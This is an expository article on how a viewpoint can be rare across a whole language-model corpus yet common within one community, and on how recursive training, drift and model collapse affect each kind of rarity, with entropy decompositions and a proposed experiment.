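# Conditional and marginal rarity of viewpoints in language models, and what recursive training does to each

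## Two ways a viewpoint can be rare

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers train these models on a corpus, a very large collection of writing, and earlier models produced a growing share of the text they gather from the web. Training each generation of models on the output of earlier ones is called recursive training. Many researchers expect it to erase rare material first, and many of them count the views of minorities as rare material.

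Whether that expectation holds for a particular view depends on what "rare" means. The marginal probability of a view is its share of the whole corpus, averaged over every community, genre and language in it. Its conditional probability is its share within one of those contexts. The two can differ greatly. For example, opposition to infant baptism makes up a tiny share of all English text but is the usual view on a Baptist discussion board.

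### From words to views

A model works in tokens, which are word-pieces of often three or four characters. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The program draws one token, appends it and repeats. For a whole text s that follows a context x, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, write the probability as the product of these steps:

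P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Every factor in a text's probability depends on what came before. Context here means anything that precedes or surrounds a text and changes what is likely to follow. A prompt is a context, and so is a genre or community that nobody names. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as the result of two draws, first a hidden context and then the words given that context. For example, the first few sentences of a post on a Baptist forum usually show where it comes from, even if it is never stated, and the probabilities for the rest shift accordingly.

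Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, measured how much two communities can differ. They sorted American Twitter users by the politicians they followed and collected about 4.76 million tweets from each party's supporters. They fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on each party's tweets. They had both copies continue the phrase "Dr. Fauci is a", about the immunologist who advised the US government during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Democratic copy gave "hero" a probability of 10.36%. In the Republican copy, the most probable word was "liar" at 2.96%, followed by "joke" and then "hero" at 2.13%.

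These are two separate models, so they don't show whether one model can hold both distributions at once. A baseline in the same paper suggests that it can. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model with no extra training, was prompted only with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think" before each name. Its answers identified the party friendlier to a public figure or group in 28 of 30 cases (93%) with the best of four prompt wordings, and in 25 (83%) with the other three. The fine-tuned pair averaged 97% at its best, and guessing "Democrats" every time would score 70%.

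A view is something other than a word or a text, because many different texts can express it. Its probability is the sum over all of them:

P(v | x) = Σ P(s | x), over every text s that expresses v

Farquhar and colleagues use this sum to detect answers that a model has made up. They put two sentences in one class only if each implies the other in context, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about the French capital. A viewpoint is a looser class, since two people can oppose infant baptism for unrelated reasons, and somebody has to decide whether their texts express the same viewpoint.

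A view's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, so a text can be rare even when its view is common. The probability of a text shrinks exponentially with its length. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, whether it is a bland editorial or a heresy. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related effect in short answers, where "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one idea, so the most likely string may not express the most likely idea.

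A rare view also doesn't need rare words. "Liar" and "hero" are both common words, and a model could keep its whole vocabulary yet still lose one of the two opinions about Fauci. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, recalls her group's machine translation experiments, in which systems preferred the French masculine *président* to the feminine *présidente*, and the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared entirely under iterative training. She writes of "many tails", in vocabulary, in grammar and across languages, and points out that infrequent words matter within specific domains. Findings like hers apply to viewpoints only when a view depends on particular words, as it may for a group that has reclaimed a slur or coined a term for itself.

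### One view, two shares

The law of total probability ties the two kinds of probability together. Write c for a context, p(c) for its context share (the fraction of the corpus that belongs to it) and p(v | c) for the share of view v within it. Then

p(v) = Σ p(c) p(v | c), over all contexts c

In an invented example, a community writes 1% of all documents, and 70% of its documents express view v, compared with 0.1% of all other documents. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, the community writes 1,000, of which 700 express v. Of the other 99,000 documents, 99 express v. The marginal share of v is therefore 799 in 100,000, or about 0.8%, and about 88% of the documents that express v come from the community.

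Suppose that every document bears on the same question and that a model reproduces this corpus perfectly. If the question is put as a bare prompt, one that names no community, genre or perspective, the model will express v in about one in 125 answers. A user who asks twenty times has about an 85% chance of never seeing the view, although the model has lost nothing. If the prompt instead begins with text that is recognisably the community's own, v appears in 70% of answers. Real prompts are seldom completely bare, since spelling, language and choice of topic carry some information about the writer, so the rate in most real cases falls between these two figures.

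Under the formula, the marginal share of v can also fall in two ways. If the community's share of the corpus halves, to 0.5%, the marginal share of v falls to about 0.45%. It falls to about the same level if the community keeps its 1% but only 35% of its documents still express v. A count over the whole corpus would therefore be about the same in both cases, even though what people in the community say is unchanged in the first and they express their leading view half as often in the second.

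### Model collapse and the claim about minorities

Recursive training can reduce the quality or diversity of models over the generations, which is usually called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, meaning its low-probability outcomes. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. They attribute collapse mainly to each generation learning from a finite sample, which can miss rare outcomes. Random change of this kind is called drift. Models too simple for the data and biases in the training procedure can make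 the collapse worse.

The often repeated claim that the tails are the first to vanish comes from this paper. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessor's output and measured the probability of the resulting texts, but did not count viewpoints. Later generations produced more of the text that was likely under the original model, along with some that the original would never have produced. In the closing discussion, they connect this to people, writing that low-probability events are "often relevant to marginalized groups".

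Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) base their argument on that connection in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that collapse removes low-probability content, and that low-resource languages, dialects and marginalized viewpoints often already have low probability in the data. If so, models would favour dominant viewpoints more with each generation and eventually drop the others. They add that generated text can more easily swamp a small body of human writing, and that poor communities cannot afford to collect more human writing. They also adopt from earlier critics the idea of value-lock, in which models reproduce older, frequent usage and so don't easily pick up the new language that social movements introduce to change perceptions.

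Other papers now repeat the claim as background. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports the argument that marginalized communities fall in underrepresented regions of the data and so may be affected by collapse earlier. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) lists disproportionate damage to minority groups among the results of follow-up work.

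Jarvis and colleagues offer little direct evidence, and they call it preliminary. They used GPT-2 to compute perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, for sentences in several languages. English and French scored low, while Indonesian and Albanian scored higher. When they added generated sentences to the pool, the scores for all the languages shifted and began to overlap, most of all for Swedish and Polish, though both have plenty of written text. These scores don't measure how common a viewpoint is, and they are a weak measure even of how rare a language is. A few words into an Albanian sentence, the language is no longer in doubt, so a high perplexity mostly reflects how poorly GPT-2 predicts the next words given that the text is Albanian, and only slightly how rarely Albanian appears.

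They cite a study of political leaning that is closer to the subject but fits the argument badly. Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 repeatedly, starting from a balanced set of US news media, and the model became biased toward right-leaning outlets. Neither side was rare in the starting data, so something other than rarity must have caused the shift.

Jarvis and colleagues call the notion of a dominant community "highly context specific", since a community may dominate one dataset and not another. They observe that users usually tell a multilingual model which language to write in, so it is unlikely to collapse in the way it would if it generated from its own overall mix of languages. They leave open what happens when a model generates only text from the edge of the distribution. They also consider a defence of collapse, which is that errors are scattered and truths are not, so repeated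 transmission might prune the errors. They reply that it can also prune expressiveness, unless someone keeps putting forgotten material back.

In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) had already objected that the term "model collapse" is used loosely. They reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, which they sort into three families. In the first, the model's average error on real data grows. In the second, the distribution changes shape: its variance shrinks, its tail disappears, its separate peaks (modes) vanish or blur together, or invented material appears. In the third, additional training data improves the model less than it used to.

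Loss of the tails and growth in average error can occur separately. In one of the best-known mathematical examples, researchers repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The curve narrows and its tails vanish, but the average error grows without limit because the curve's centre drifts away from its starting point.

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the catastrophic predictions of model collapse. Many of the alarming experiments discard all existing data after each generation and train the next model only on the latest output, which is not how anyone builds a web corpus. If generated text is added to the old human text instead, theory and experiments both indicate that average error does not grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated that, under a simple model of collapse, humanity could train trillions of models on web-scale data before noticing the onset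 of total collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues are much less reassuring about tails. They forecast that real tail data and modes "will be lost", though how much and how fast is unclear, and that subgroups will often bear the harm. The results on accumulating data do not help here, because they concern average error, and as far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had worked out what accumulation does under the other definitions. A community that writes 1% of the documents contributes about 1% of that average, so a model could get much worse at that community's texts with little visible effect on the average.

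Jarvis and colleagues say they agree with all this, and they answer the "trillions of models" by noting that the calculation assumes a large amount of data, which many communities and languages do not have. That reply seems fair, but it changes the distribution under discussion from the text of the whole web to the text of one community.

### Tail of which distribution?

That switch is easy to miss, and a good deal depends on it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe tail data, informally, as real data with low probability under the distribution of all real data. By that standard v, at 0.8%, belongs to the tail. Within its own community v stands at 70% and is the peak. So "tails vanish first" puts v among the early casualties if the relevant distribution is the marginal one, and among the last if it is the conditional one and the community's text stays in the corpus. (If the whole community dropped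 out, "loss of a mode" would arguably describe the event better than "loss of a tail".)

The word "minority view" covers at least three situations, which the same invented corpus can illustrate:

| View | Share in the community (1% of documents) | Share elsewhere | Marginal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority view | 70% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Minority within the minority | 5% | 0% | 0.05% |
| View held thinly everywhere | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

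A local majority view, such as v, is rare overall but the most common view in its own context. Based on the formula alone, context should be able to protect it if the community's documents remain in the corpus and the prompt or preceding text points to the community. Either condition can fail, and the formula doesn't show how often that happens.

The minority within a minority is a dissenting position inside a small community. In the table, 5% of the community's documents express it and no other documents do. Knowing the context raises its probability from 0.05% to 5%, but it is still a small minority there. Jarvis and colleagues remark that most people belong to a minority in some respect, and this is equally true within small communities. A model could faithfully reproduce such a community's typical opinion and still have lost the dissenting one.

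A view can also have the same marginal share as v but be spread evenly, with a share of 0.8% in every context. Knowing the context doesn't change how likely such a view is, and no context protects it by making it more common. An example would be an unusual moral conviction whose holders have never found each other. The number of views like this depends on how finely one divides the contexts. A conviction spread evenly across communities may still cluster in one genre, such as diaries, and a model trained on enough diaries could learn that it is more common there.

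## How to measure loss within a context and loss across the whole corpus

A researcher can distinguish a change of opinion inside a community from a change in the community's size only by measuring the variety within contexts separately from the differences between them. Information theory has an exact formula for separating the two.

### Splitting variety into two parts

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let V be the view that a randomly chosen document expresses and C the context it comes from. Then

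H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), over all views v

This is the uncertainty of someone who has to guess the view without knowing anything about the document. Someone who knows which community wrote it is less uncertain on average. Their remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(V|C), which is the entropy inside each context, averaged over the contexts in proportion to their shares. The difference is the mutual information I(V;C), which measures how much the context reveals about the view. So

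H(V) = H(V|C) + I(V;C)

In the earlier example, a community writes 1% of the corpus's documents, and 70% of those documents express v, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. If every document without v counts as expressing the opposite view, v has an overall share of about 0.8%, which gives H(V) = 0.067 bits. The 70/30 split inside the community has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and the 0.1/99.9 split elsewhere has an entropy of 0.011 bits. Weighted by 1% and 99%, these give H(V|C) = 0.020 bits. The difference between H(V) and H(V|C), 0.047 bits, is the mutual information. These values are small because almost everyone in the corpus agrees, but knowing the community removes about 70% of the uncertainty about the viewpoint.

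### Three losses behind one score

A single diversity score for a whole corpus tracks H(V) or something close to it, and it can obscure at least three different losses.

The first is local settling. Suppose 100 communities of equal size are each split 70/30 on a question, with the same view more common in all of them. Each then settles on a single view, 70 of them on the more common one and 30 on the other. The corpus is still split 70/30, so H(V) doesn't change. But no community has any dissent left, and a prompt that identifies one of them now gets the same answer every time.

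In the second, the community's share of the corpus falls from 1% to 0.1%, but 70% of its documents still express v. The marginal share of v therefore drops from about 0.8% to 0.17%.

The third is blending, in which the rate of v in every context drifts to the overall average. The view now appears in 0.8% of the community's documents and 0.8% of everyone else's. Its marginal share is unchanged, but naming the community in a prompt no longer makes the model more likely to express it.

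| | Marginal share of v | H(V) | H(V\|C) | I(V;C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 communities, each split 70/30 | 30% | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| After local settling | 30% | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
| One community with 1% of the corpus | 0.8% | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| After the community shrinks | 0.17% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| After blending | 0.8% | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0 |

(Entropies are in bits. In the first two rows, v is the less common view.)

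The overall score H(V) does not detect local settling or blending at all. It falls when the community shrinks, but it would fall just as much if the community stayed at 1% and the share of v inside it dropped from 70% to about 7%.

H(V|C) can mislead as well. It more than triples under blending, so a researcher who measured only the variety within contexts would report an improvement. It also falls when the community shrinks, because the most divided context then has less weight in the average. Keeping each context's weight at its original share fixes this second problem, and H(V|C) then stays at 0.020.

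Entropy also doesn't depend on which view has which share. If support for v inside the community fell from 70% to 30%, the local majority would become a minority, but the community's entropy would still be 0.881 bits. The shares therefore have to appear next to the entropies.

### Measuring texts that nobody has sorted

The formula requires every text to be labelled by view and by context. Without those labels, researchers often measure how similar the texts are instead. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, estimates the effective number of different items in a set. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers, so that similar outputs get similar lists. A similarity function compares every pair of outputs, which gives a matrix K with ones on the diagonal. Dividing K by the number of outputs makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the shares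 in the entropy formula. The score is the exponential of that entropy. Ten identical outputs score 1, and ten outputs with nothing in common score 10.

Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, point out that this number mixes variety that comes from the prompts with variety that comes from the model. They add a second table for the similarity of the prompts and multiply the two tables entry by entry, so that a pair scores high only if both its prompts and its outputs are alike. The entropy of this combined table, minus the entropy of the prompt table, is a conditional entropy, and its exponential is the Conditional-Vendi score. The exponential of the mutual information is called Information-Vendi. Because exponentials turn sums into products,

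Vendi = Conditional-Vendi × Information-Vendi

The Vendi score for the 100 communities is 1.84 both before and after they settle, if two texts count as fully similar when they express the same view and fully different otherwise, and the same rule applies to communities. The score is the product of diversity within communities and diversity between them, and settling changes these factors from 1.84 × 1 to 1 × 1.84.

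Jalali and colleagues tested Conditional-Vendi on pictures of up to ten kinds of animals from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. One set of prompts asked only for "an animal", and the other named the species. The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of species in both sets. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly when the prompts left the species open, but only slightly when they named it. They also had the language model Llama 2 write 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random sampling is). Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.4 at the lowest temperature to 49.6 at the highest.

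Conditional-Vendi gives small communities little weight too. Jalali and colleagues prove that when the prompts form well-separated groups, the logarithm of a truncated version of the score is close to an average of the entropies within the groups, weighted by each group's share of the prompts. A community that supplies 1% of the prompts therefore gets 1% of the weight. Their second score, Conditional-RKE, needs fewer samples but weights groups by the squares of their shares, so that community would get about 0.01% of the weight if all other prompts formed a single group. Averages like these can hide large differences between groups. For one image model, Conditional-Vendi was 82.8 for prompts about dogs and 21.3 for prompts about airplanes.

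The full Conditional-Vendi score had not converged at 25,000 samples, the most that was practical to compute, while the truncated version and Conditional-RKE converged before 15,000. Jalali and colleagues also warn that the choice of embedding can bias the results. For viewpoints, this is probably a bigger obstacle than sample size. An embedding that mostly reflects topic would place an attack on infant baptism next to a defence of it, so losing either would barely change the score.

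### Variety per input and across inputs

An older and simpler pair of measures needs several outputs for each prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. Per-input diversity is the diversity of the 16 outputs for one input, averaged over all 500 inputs. Across-input diversity is the diversity of a set of 500 outputs, one for each input. The first describes what the model produces given an input, and the second what it produces over the whole range of inputs. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward outputs that people prefer, reduced the first much more than the second.)

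If each input came from a different community, local settling would reduce per-input diversity and blending could raise it, both without changing across-input diversity. A shrinking community would change neither measure, because the researcher decides how many prompts each community gets. Detecting that loss requires letting the model write without a prompt and counting how often each community appears.

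The result also depends on how difference is measured. Kirk and colleagues used three metrics: one counts distinct runs of words, one compares sentence embeddings, and one uses a separate model to count how often sentences contradict or imply each other. The last comes closest to measuring differences in viewpoint, since opposing views should contradict each other. But with only 16 outputs per input, a view the model expresses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing.

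Length is another complication. Kirk and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to write longer texts and that most diversity metrics change with length. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, deal with this by including length in the entropy. If X is the prompt, N the length of the response and Y its text, then

H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X)

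The first term is uncertainty about how long the response will be, and the second is uncertainty about its content once the length is fixed. Both are conditional on the prompt, so this measure covers only variety within a context. It also measures the variety of texts, not of views, so a model that expressed one opinion in a thousand wordings would score high even though H(V|C) is zero.

### Forecasting the loss of a rare mode

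All of these measures describe a loss that has already happened. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan try to predict one. They distinguish a rare region, which contains all examples of the rare type, from its core, which contains only the most typical ones. They forecast the probability that the core will have less than half of its original share after six rounds of recursive training.

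Each round trains a new model on 128 examples, a fixed number of them fresh real ones and the rest generated by the previous model. Some or all of the generated examples may also get random noise. If the rare type makes up 5% of the real data, a training set contains six or seven rare examples on average, and chance can easily change that number. The researchers calculate this part exactly, from the probabilities that a fresh, a generated or a noisy example is rare. What a model does with a given number of rare examples depends on the type of model, so they measure it by training many models for a single generation. The forecast combines both parts:

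Risk = μ × P₀ × P₁ × … × P₅ × h

Here μ gives the probability of each possible number of rare examples at the start. Each P is a table of the probabilities of moving from one number to another in a single round, and h gives the probability that a model trained on a given number of rare examples ends up below the threshold.

The researchers fixed the forecasts before running any of the full six-round chains used to check them, which makes the test stricter than usual. They tried ten types of generative model on points in a plane. For nine of them, the forecast risk for the core differed from the observed risk by 2.60 to 5.69 percentage points on average. In one setting, the forecast was 25.6% and the observed risk was 26.4%. The forecast for the tenth, a standard version of the image-generation method DDIM, was off by 16.38 points. Its errors built up from round to round in a way that single-generation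 measurements couldn't capture, and a modified sampler reduced the error to 4.91 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, T-shirts served as the common type and bags as the rare one. The average error there was 3.35 points over 16 settings without noise. Chance variation in the test chains alone would produce an error of about 2.77 points.

The modes in these experiments are marginal, because the generators receive no prompts, labels or other context and so there is no way to request the rare type. The experiments also didn't use language models. Treating one community's writing as the whole dataset and its dissenters as the rare mode would make the forecast conditional, but this new application would need its own test.

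The distinction between region and core matters for measuring viewpoints. In a noisy version of the clothing experiment, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags after six rounds, about as many as at the start. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without noise. Noise pushed some T-shirts into the region the classifier labelled as bags, and it pushed typical bags away from the core. A classifier that counts posts against infant baptism could presumably miss a similar change, if vague or confused posts replaced the arguments that Baptists actually make.

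### What collapse studies report

Studies of model collapse usually report the model's average error on real data, the overall variance or diversity of its output, or the loss of tails and modes. Schaeffer and colleagues collected eight definitions of model collapse, which *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats. Most of them use one of these measures, and none refers to variety within a context.

Whether a model is judged to have collapsed can depend on the choice of measure. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The group that ran the experiment called this collapse, because the error had grown. A second group concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

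Average error is a poor way to detect blending. In the example, a fully blended model's average loss in predicting the view in a real document would be 0.047 bits higher, which equals the mutual information it has lost. A text of 100 tokens, each predicted with a probability of one half, has a total loss of 100 bits, so the increase would be about 0.05%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also mention tail risk, the average error on tail data alone. It is more sensitive to rare material, but it would average the errors on a community's majority and dissenting views together.

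Of the listed definitions, the one about modes comes closest to describing the three losses, because it covers both the disappearance of modes and their "entanglement". If each community is a mode, a shrinking community is on its way to disappearing, and blending is a form of entanglement. If a study reports only that modes were lost or entangled, readers can't tell which of these happened. No definition on the list covers local settling unless someone applies the one based on shrinking variance to each community separately.

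Averaging over repeated experiments can also hide the loss of viewpoints. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse as the near certainty that a single chain of models ends up some fixed distance from the truth, given enough generations and data. It argues that developers of large models get one chain and never see the average of many. If 100 chains each settle on one view, 70 on the first and 30 on the second, their average is still 70/30, even though each chain has lost a view. This is the same pattern as local settling, in which communities rather than chains each settle on one view.

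### An experiment that would separate the three losses

To distinguish local settling, shrinking and blending, an experiment could use a corpus in which every document has a known community and a known position on a few questions. Some communities should be internally divided. Some, including at least one small community, should have a majority view that is rare elsewhere, so that there are differences between communities for blending to erase.

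Each generation of models would then write the training corpus for the next, in two versions of the experiment. In the first, the models would write without prompts, so the communities' shares could change. In the second, the researchers would keep the shares fixed by prompting for each community in its original proportion. If a view's marginal share fell only in the first version, the likely cause would be a decline in its community's share. A third version could use generated text for only some communities, to test whether a loss there spreads to the rest.

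After every generation, the researchers would measure the communities' shares in unprompted text, each view's share when a prompt points to a given community, and each view's share in answers to a bare prompt. The first two are enough to tell the pure cases apart:

| | Communities' shares in unprompted text | Views' shares within each community |
|---|---|---|
| Local settling | Unchanged | Move to 0% or 100%, in different directions |
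| Shrinking community | The community's share falls | Unchanged |
| Blending | Unchanged | Converge on the overall average |

Real losses may well combine loss within a context and loss across the whole corpus. The entropies would help show how much each contributes, provided the weights stay at the original shares.

The hardest part is probably identifying which community each post comes from. If the classifier uses the view itself, it will assign a Baptist post that no longer opposes infant baptism to another community, and a change of opinion among Baptists will look like a decline in their share of the corpus. The classifier should therefore use features unrelated to the view, such as a forum's formatting or usual greetings.

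The number of samples also matters. In 10,000 unprompted documents, a community with a 1% share should appear about 100 times, and one with a 0.1% share about 10 times. Within a community, 400 answers would be enough to estimate a position's 70% share to within about 4.5 percentage points. Asking for short answers and sorting them by position would remove most of the length problem, and people should read a sample to check that the typical arguments survive. Researchers should also repeat the whole chain of recursive training several times and report each run separately.

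## Sampling loss inside one context

A community's opinions can converge on one view by chance alone, even if the community keeps its share of the corpus and no step in the training favours either view. The cause is drift, the random change that arises when each generation of models learns from a limited number of texts. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect in a language model simple enough to analyse exactly.

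### Count, sample, refit

The model predicts the next token from its context, the few tokens before it. It treats each context separately, so data from one context don't affect its predictions in another. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to the tokens that actually occur, and with separate contexts it does best by matching the frequencies observed in each. If "liar" follows a certain context in 3 of 100 samples, the model gives it a probability of 3% there.

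Recursive training in a fixed context therefore repeats three steps:

1. Count how often each option appears among n samples, and use the fractions as probabilities.
2. Draw n new samples from those probabilities.
3. Discard the old samples and count again.

The same steps apply to viewpoints if each document counts as one draw that either expresses view v or doesn't, even though many different texts can express v. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves a similar result for the combined share of any chosen set of words.

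Suppose a community contributes 100 documents per generation and 70% of its writing expresses v. One generation's sample might contain 73 documents with v. The next model then writes v 73% of the time, and its sample might contain 69 or 78. Nothing pulls the share back toward 70%, because each model is trained only on the latest sample. If the count reaches 0 or 100, either v or the opposing view has disappeared from the sample, and no later model can produce it.

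Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century as the Wright-Fisher model. In a population of fixed size, each new member copies the gene variant of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. No variant has an advantage, but their shares drift at random until only one remains (fixation). Riis proves that the match is exact for a model that only counts words and whose output replaces the whole corpus each generation. Seddik and colleagues' model is the same process for a fixed context, with documents or tokens in place of individuals.

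### What happens to a 70% majority

If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the expected share of v stays at 70% however many generations pass. Drift therefore has no bias against rare views, but it still threatens them because a view with few copies can easily disappear by chance, and it cannot return once it does.

The average hides a steady loss of variety within each run. Seddik and colleagues measure this with S, the sum of the squared shares, which is the probability that two randomly drawn documents express the same view. With a 70/30 split, S is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two documents from a new model may both trace back to the same training document, which has a probability of 1/n, and then they agree for certain. Otherwise they agree as often as two documents did before. Repeating this for m generations gives an expected value of

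S_m = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m × (1 − S_0)

With n = 100, the expected probability that two documents disagree shrinks by 1% of its current value each generation, from 42% at the start to 21% after 69 generations.

Every run eventually ends with the local majority view, v, at either 0% or 100%. Since v's average share over all runs stays at its starting value of 70%, v takes over in 70% of runs and disappears from its own community in the other 30%. In general, the probability that an option takes over equals its starting share. Small samples alone can therefore cause many communities to each settle on a single view.

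Seddik and colleagues call the end state total collapse and prove that the average time to reach it lies between roughly n and n² generations. For the 70/30 community with n = 100, their bounds are 84 and 4,159 generations. Their simulations suggest that the true figure is much closer to the lower bound. A standard approximation from population genetics, which treats the share as changing continuously (the diffusion approximation), gives

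T ≈ −2n × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

For p = 0.7 and n = 100, v either takes over or disappears after about 122 generations on average. Runs in which it takes over last 103 generations on average, and runs in which it disappears last 166.

At one generation of models a year, 122 generations would take more than a century. But the time is proportional to n, so if the community contributed only five documents per generation, one view would take over after about six generations on average.

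### A larger share of a smaller sample

A view with a share of 0.8% would do far worse than v in a sample of 100 documents. It would have an expected 0.8 copies and a 45% chance of disappearing in the first generation, and it would take over in only 0.8% of runs. Since v's marginal share is also 0.8%, context seems to protect v greatly.

But the comparison is unfair because the whole corpus is also much larger. If a community's 100 documents make up 1% of the corpus, the corpus contains 10,000 documents. About 80 of these express v, 70 from the community and 10 from everyone else.

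| Share of the view | Documents per generation | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing in one generation | Chance of disappearing eventually | Average generations until one view takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (v in its community) | 100 | 70 | about 10⁻⁵² | 30% | 122 |
| 0.8% (a rare view in an equally small sample) | 100 | 0.8 | 45% | 99.2% | 9 |
| 0.8% (v in the whole corpus) | 10,000 | 80 | about 10⁻³⁵ | 99.2% | 932 |

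Seddik and colleagues point out that dividing a corpus into many contexts leaves few samples in each, so total collapse in any given context should come fairly quickly. The number of possible contexts grows very fast with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion contexts of two tokens.

The probability that a view with share p is missing from n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of copies. Moving from the whole corpus to the community multiplies v's share by about 88 but divides the number of documents by 100, so the expected number of copies falls only from 80 to 70. Whether a view survives a single generation depends mainly on how many documents express it, and that number doesn't increase when the context is named.

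This rule is less exact for large shares. For example, in a corpus of 300 documents, the community would contribute three. The chance that v is missing from those three is 2.7%, compared with 9% for the whole corpus. The viewpoint seems safer within the community because the calculation fixes the community's count at three. If that count also varied by chance, v would be missing from the community's documents 12% of the time, including cases where the community contributes no documents.

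The number of copies also governs the risk over several generations. Each document leaves one copy of its view in the next generation on average, but it has a 37% chance of leaving none. The chance that a document still has descendants after t generations is about 2/t. A rare view survives if at least one of its documents has descendants. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derive a matching formula for the probability that a rare option has disappeared by generation t:

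P(gone by t) ≈ e^(−2np/t)

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove a bound of the same form. A word that occurs λ times in the original data survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k), so the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to its original count. They conclude that relatively frequent words may take a very large number of generations to forget. This result is more informative than the earlier bounds on total collapse, which concern only the moment when a single option remains. With a corpus of a million tokens, total collapse would take on the order of a million generations, and most words would have disappeared long before then.

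By this formula, a dissenting view with five copies in the community has about a 40% chance of disappearing within ten generations. The risk for v, which has 70 copies, is negligible over the same period.

In the long run, v's high share within the community makes it more likely to survive. A model that ignores communities and treats the corpus as a single pool, in which v has about 80 copies, loses v within 100 generations in about 20% of runs and eventually in 99.2%. A model that keeps the community separate has only 70 copies of v, but loses it within 100 generations in about 9% of runs and eventually in 30%. This is because a local majority can take over its community by drift, while a view with a 0.8% share almost never takes over the pool. Context therefore gives v little protection against disappearing at the next step but a good deal against disappearing eventually, provided that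 the model keeps the contexts apart and the community keeps supplying 100 documents.

### How closely trained models follow drift

Benati and colleagues tested their formula on a small neural network that learned sequences of 30 states. Each state depended on the one before it, so every state served as a context for the next. The forecast used only each state's overall share, not these contexts. Across 100 runs, the first state disappeared after an average of 311 generations, and the forecast still matched the observed times. This supports counting copies over the whole dataset to predict whether something disappears everywhere. A state could have stopped following one particular predecessor much earlier without affecting the result.

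Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the drift prediction on trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. The first model learned from 30,000 tokens of either Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each later model learned from the previous one's output. After 12 generations, the training text contained 20% of its original rare words for Darwin and 18% for Melville. Le predicted these losses from the word frequencies alone and was never off by more than 3 percentage points.

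The prediction worked less well for OPT-125m, a small pretrained transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's large language models). After ten generations, its training text still contained 59% of the original rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Le's likely explanation is that every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which could supply rare words the latest corpus had lost. Developers who build each new model on an older base model may get some of the same protection, at least for views the base model had learned.

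Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that networks can collapse faster or more slowly than drift predicts. Two kinds of sequence-generating network gave some probability to items they had never seen in training, and they collapsed more slowly. An image-generating network concentrated on its most common types and collapsed faster. Trained only on its predecessors' pictures of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. Sampling at a low temperature similarly concentrates output on the most common types. Drift is therefore a baseline for comparison, and a real model can lose views at a different rate.

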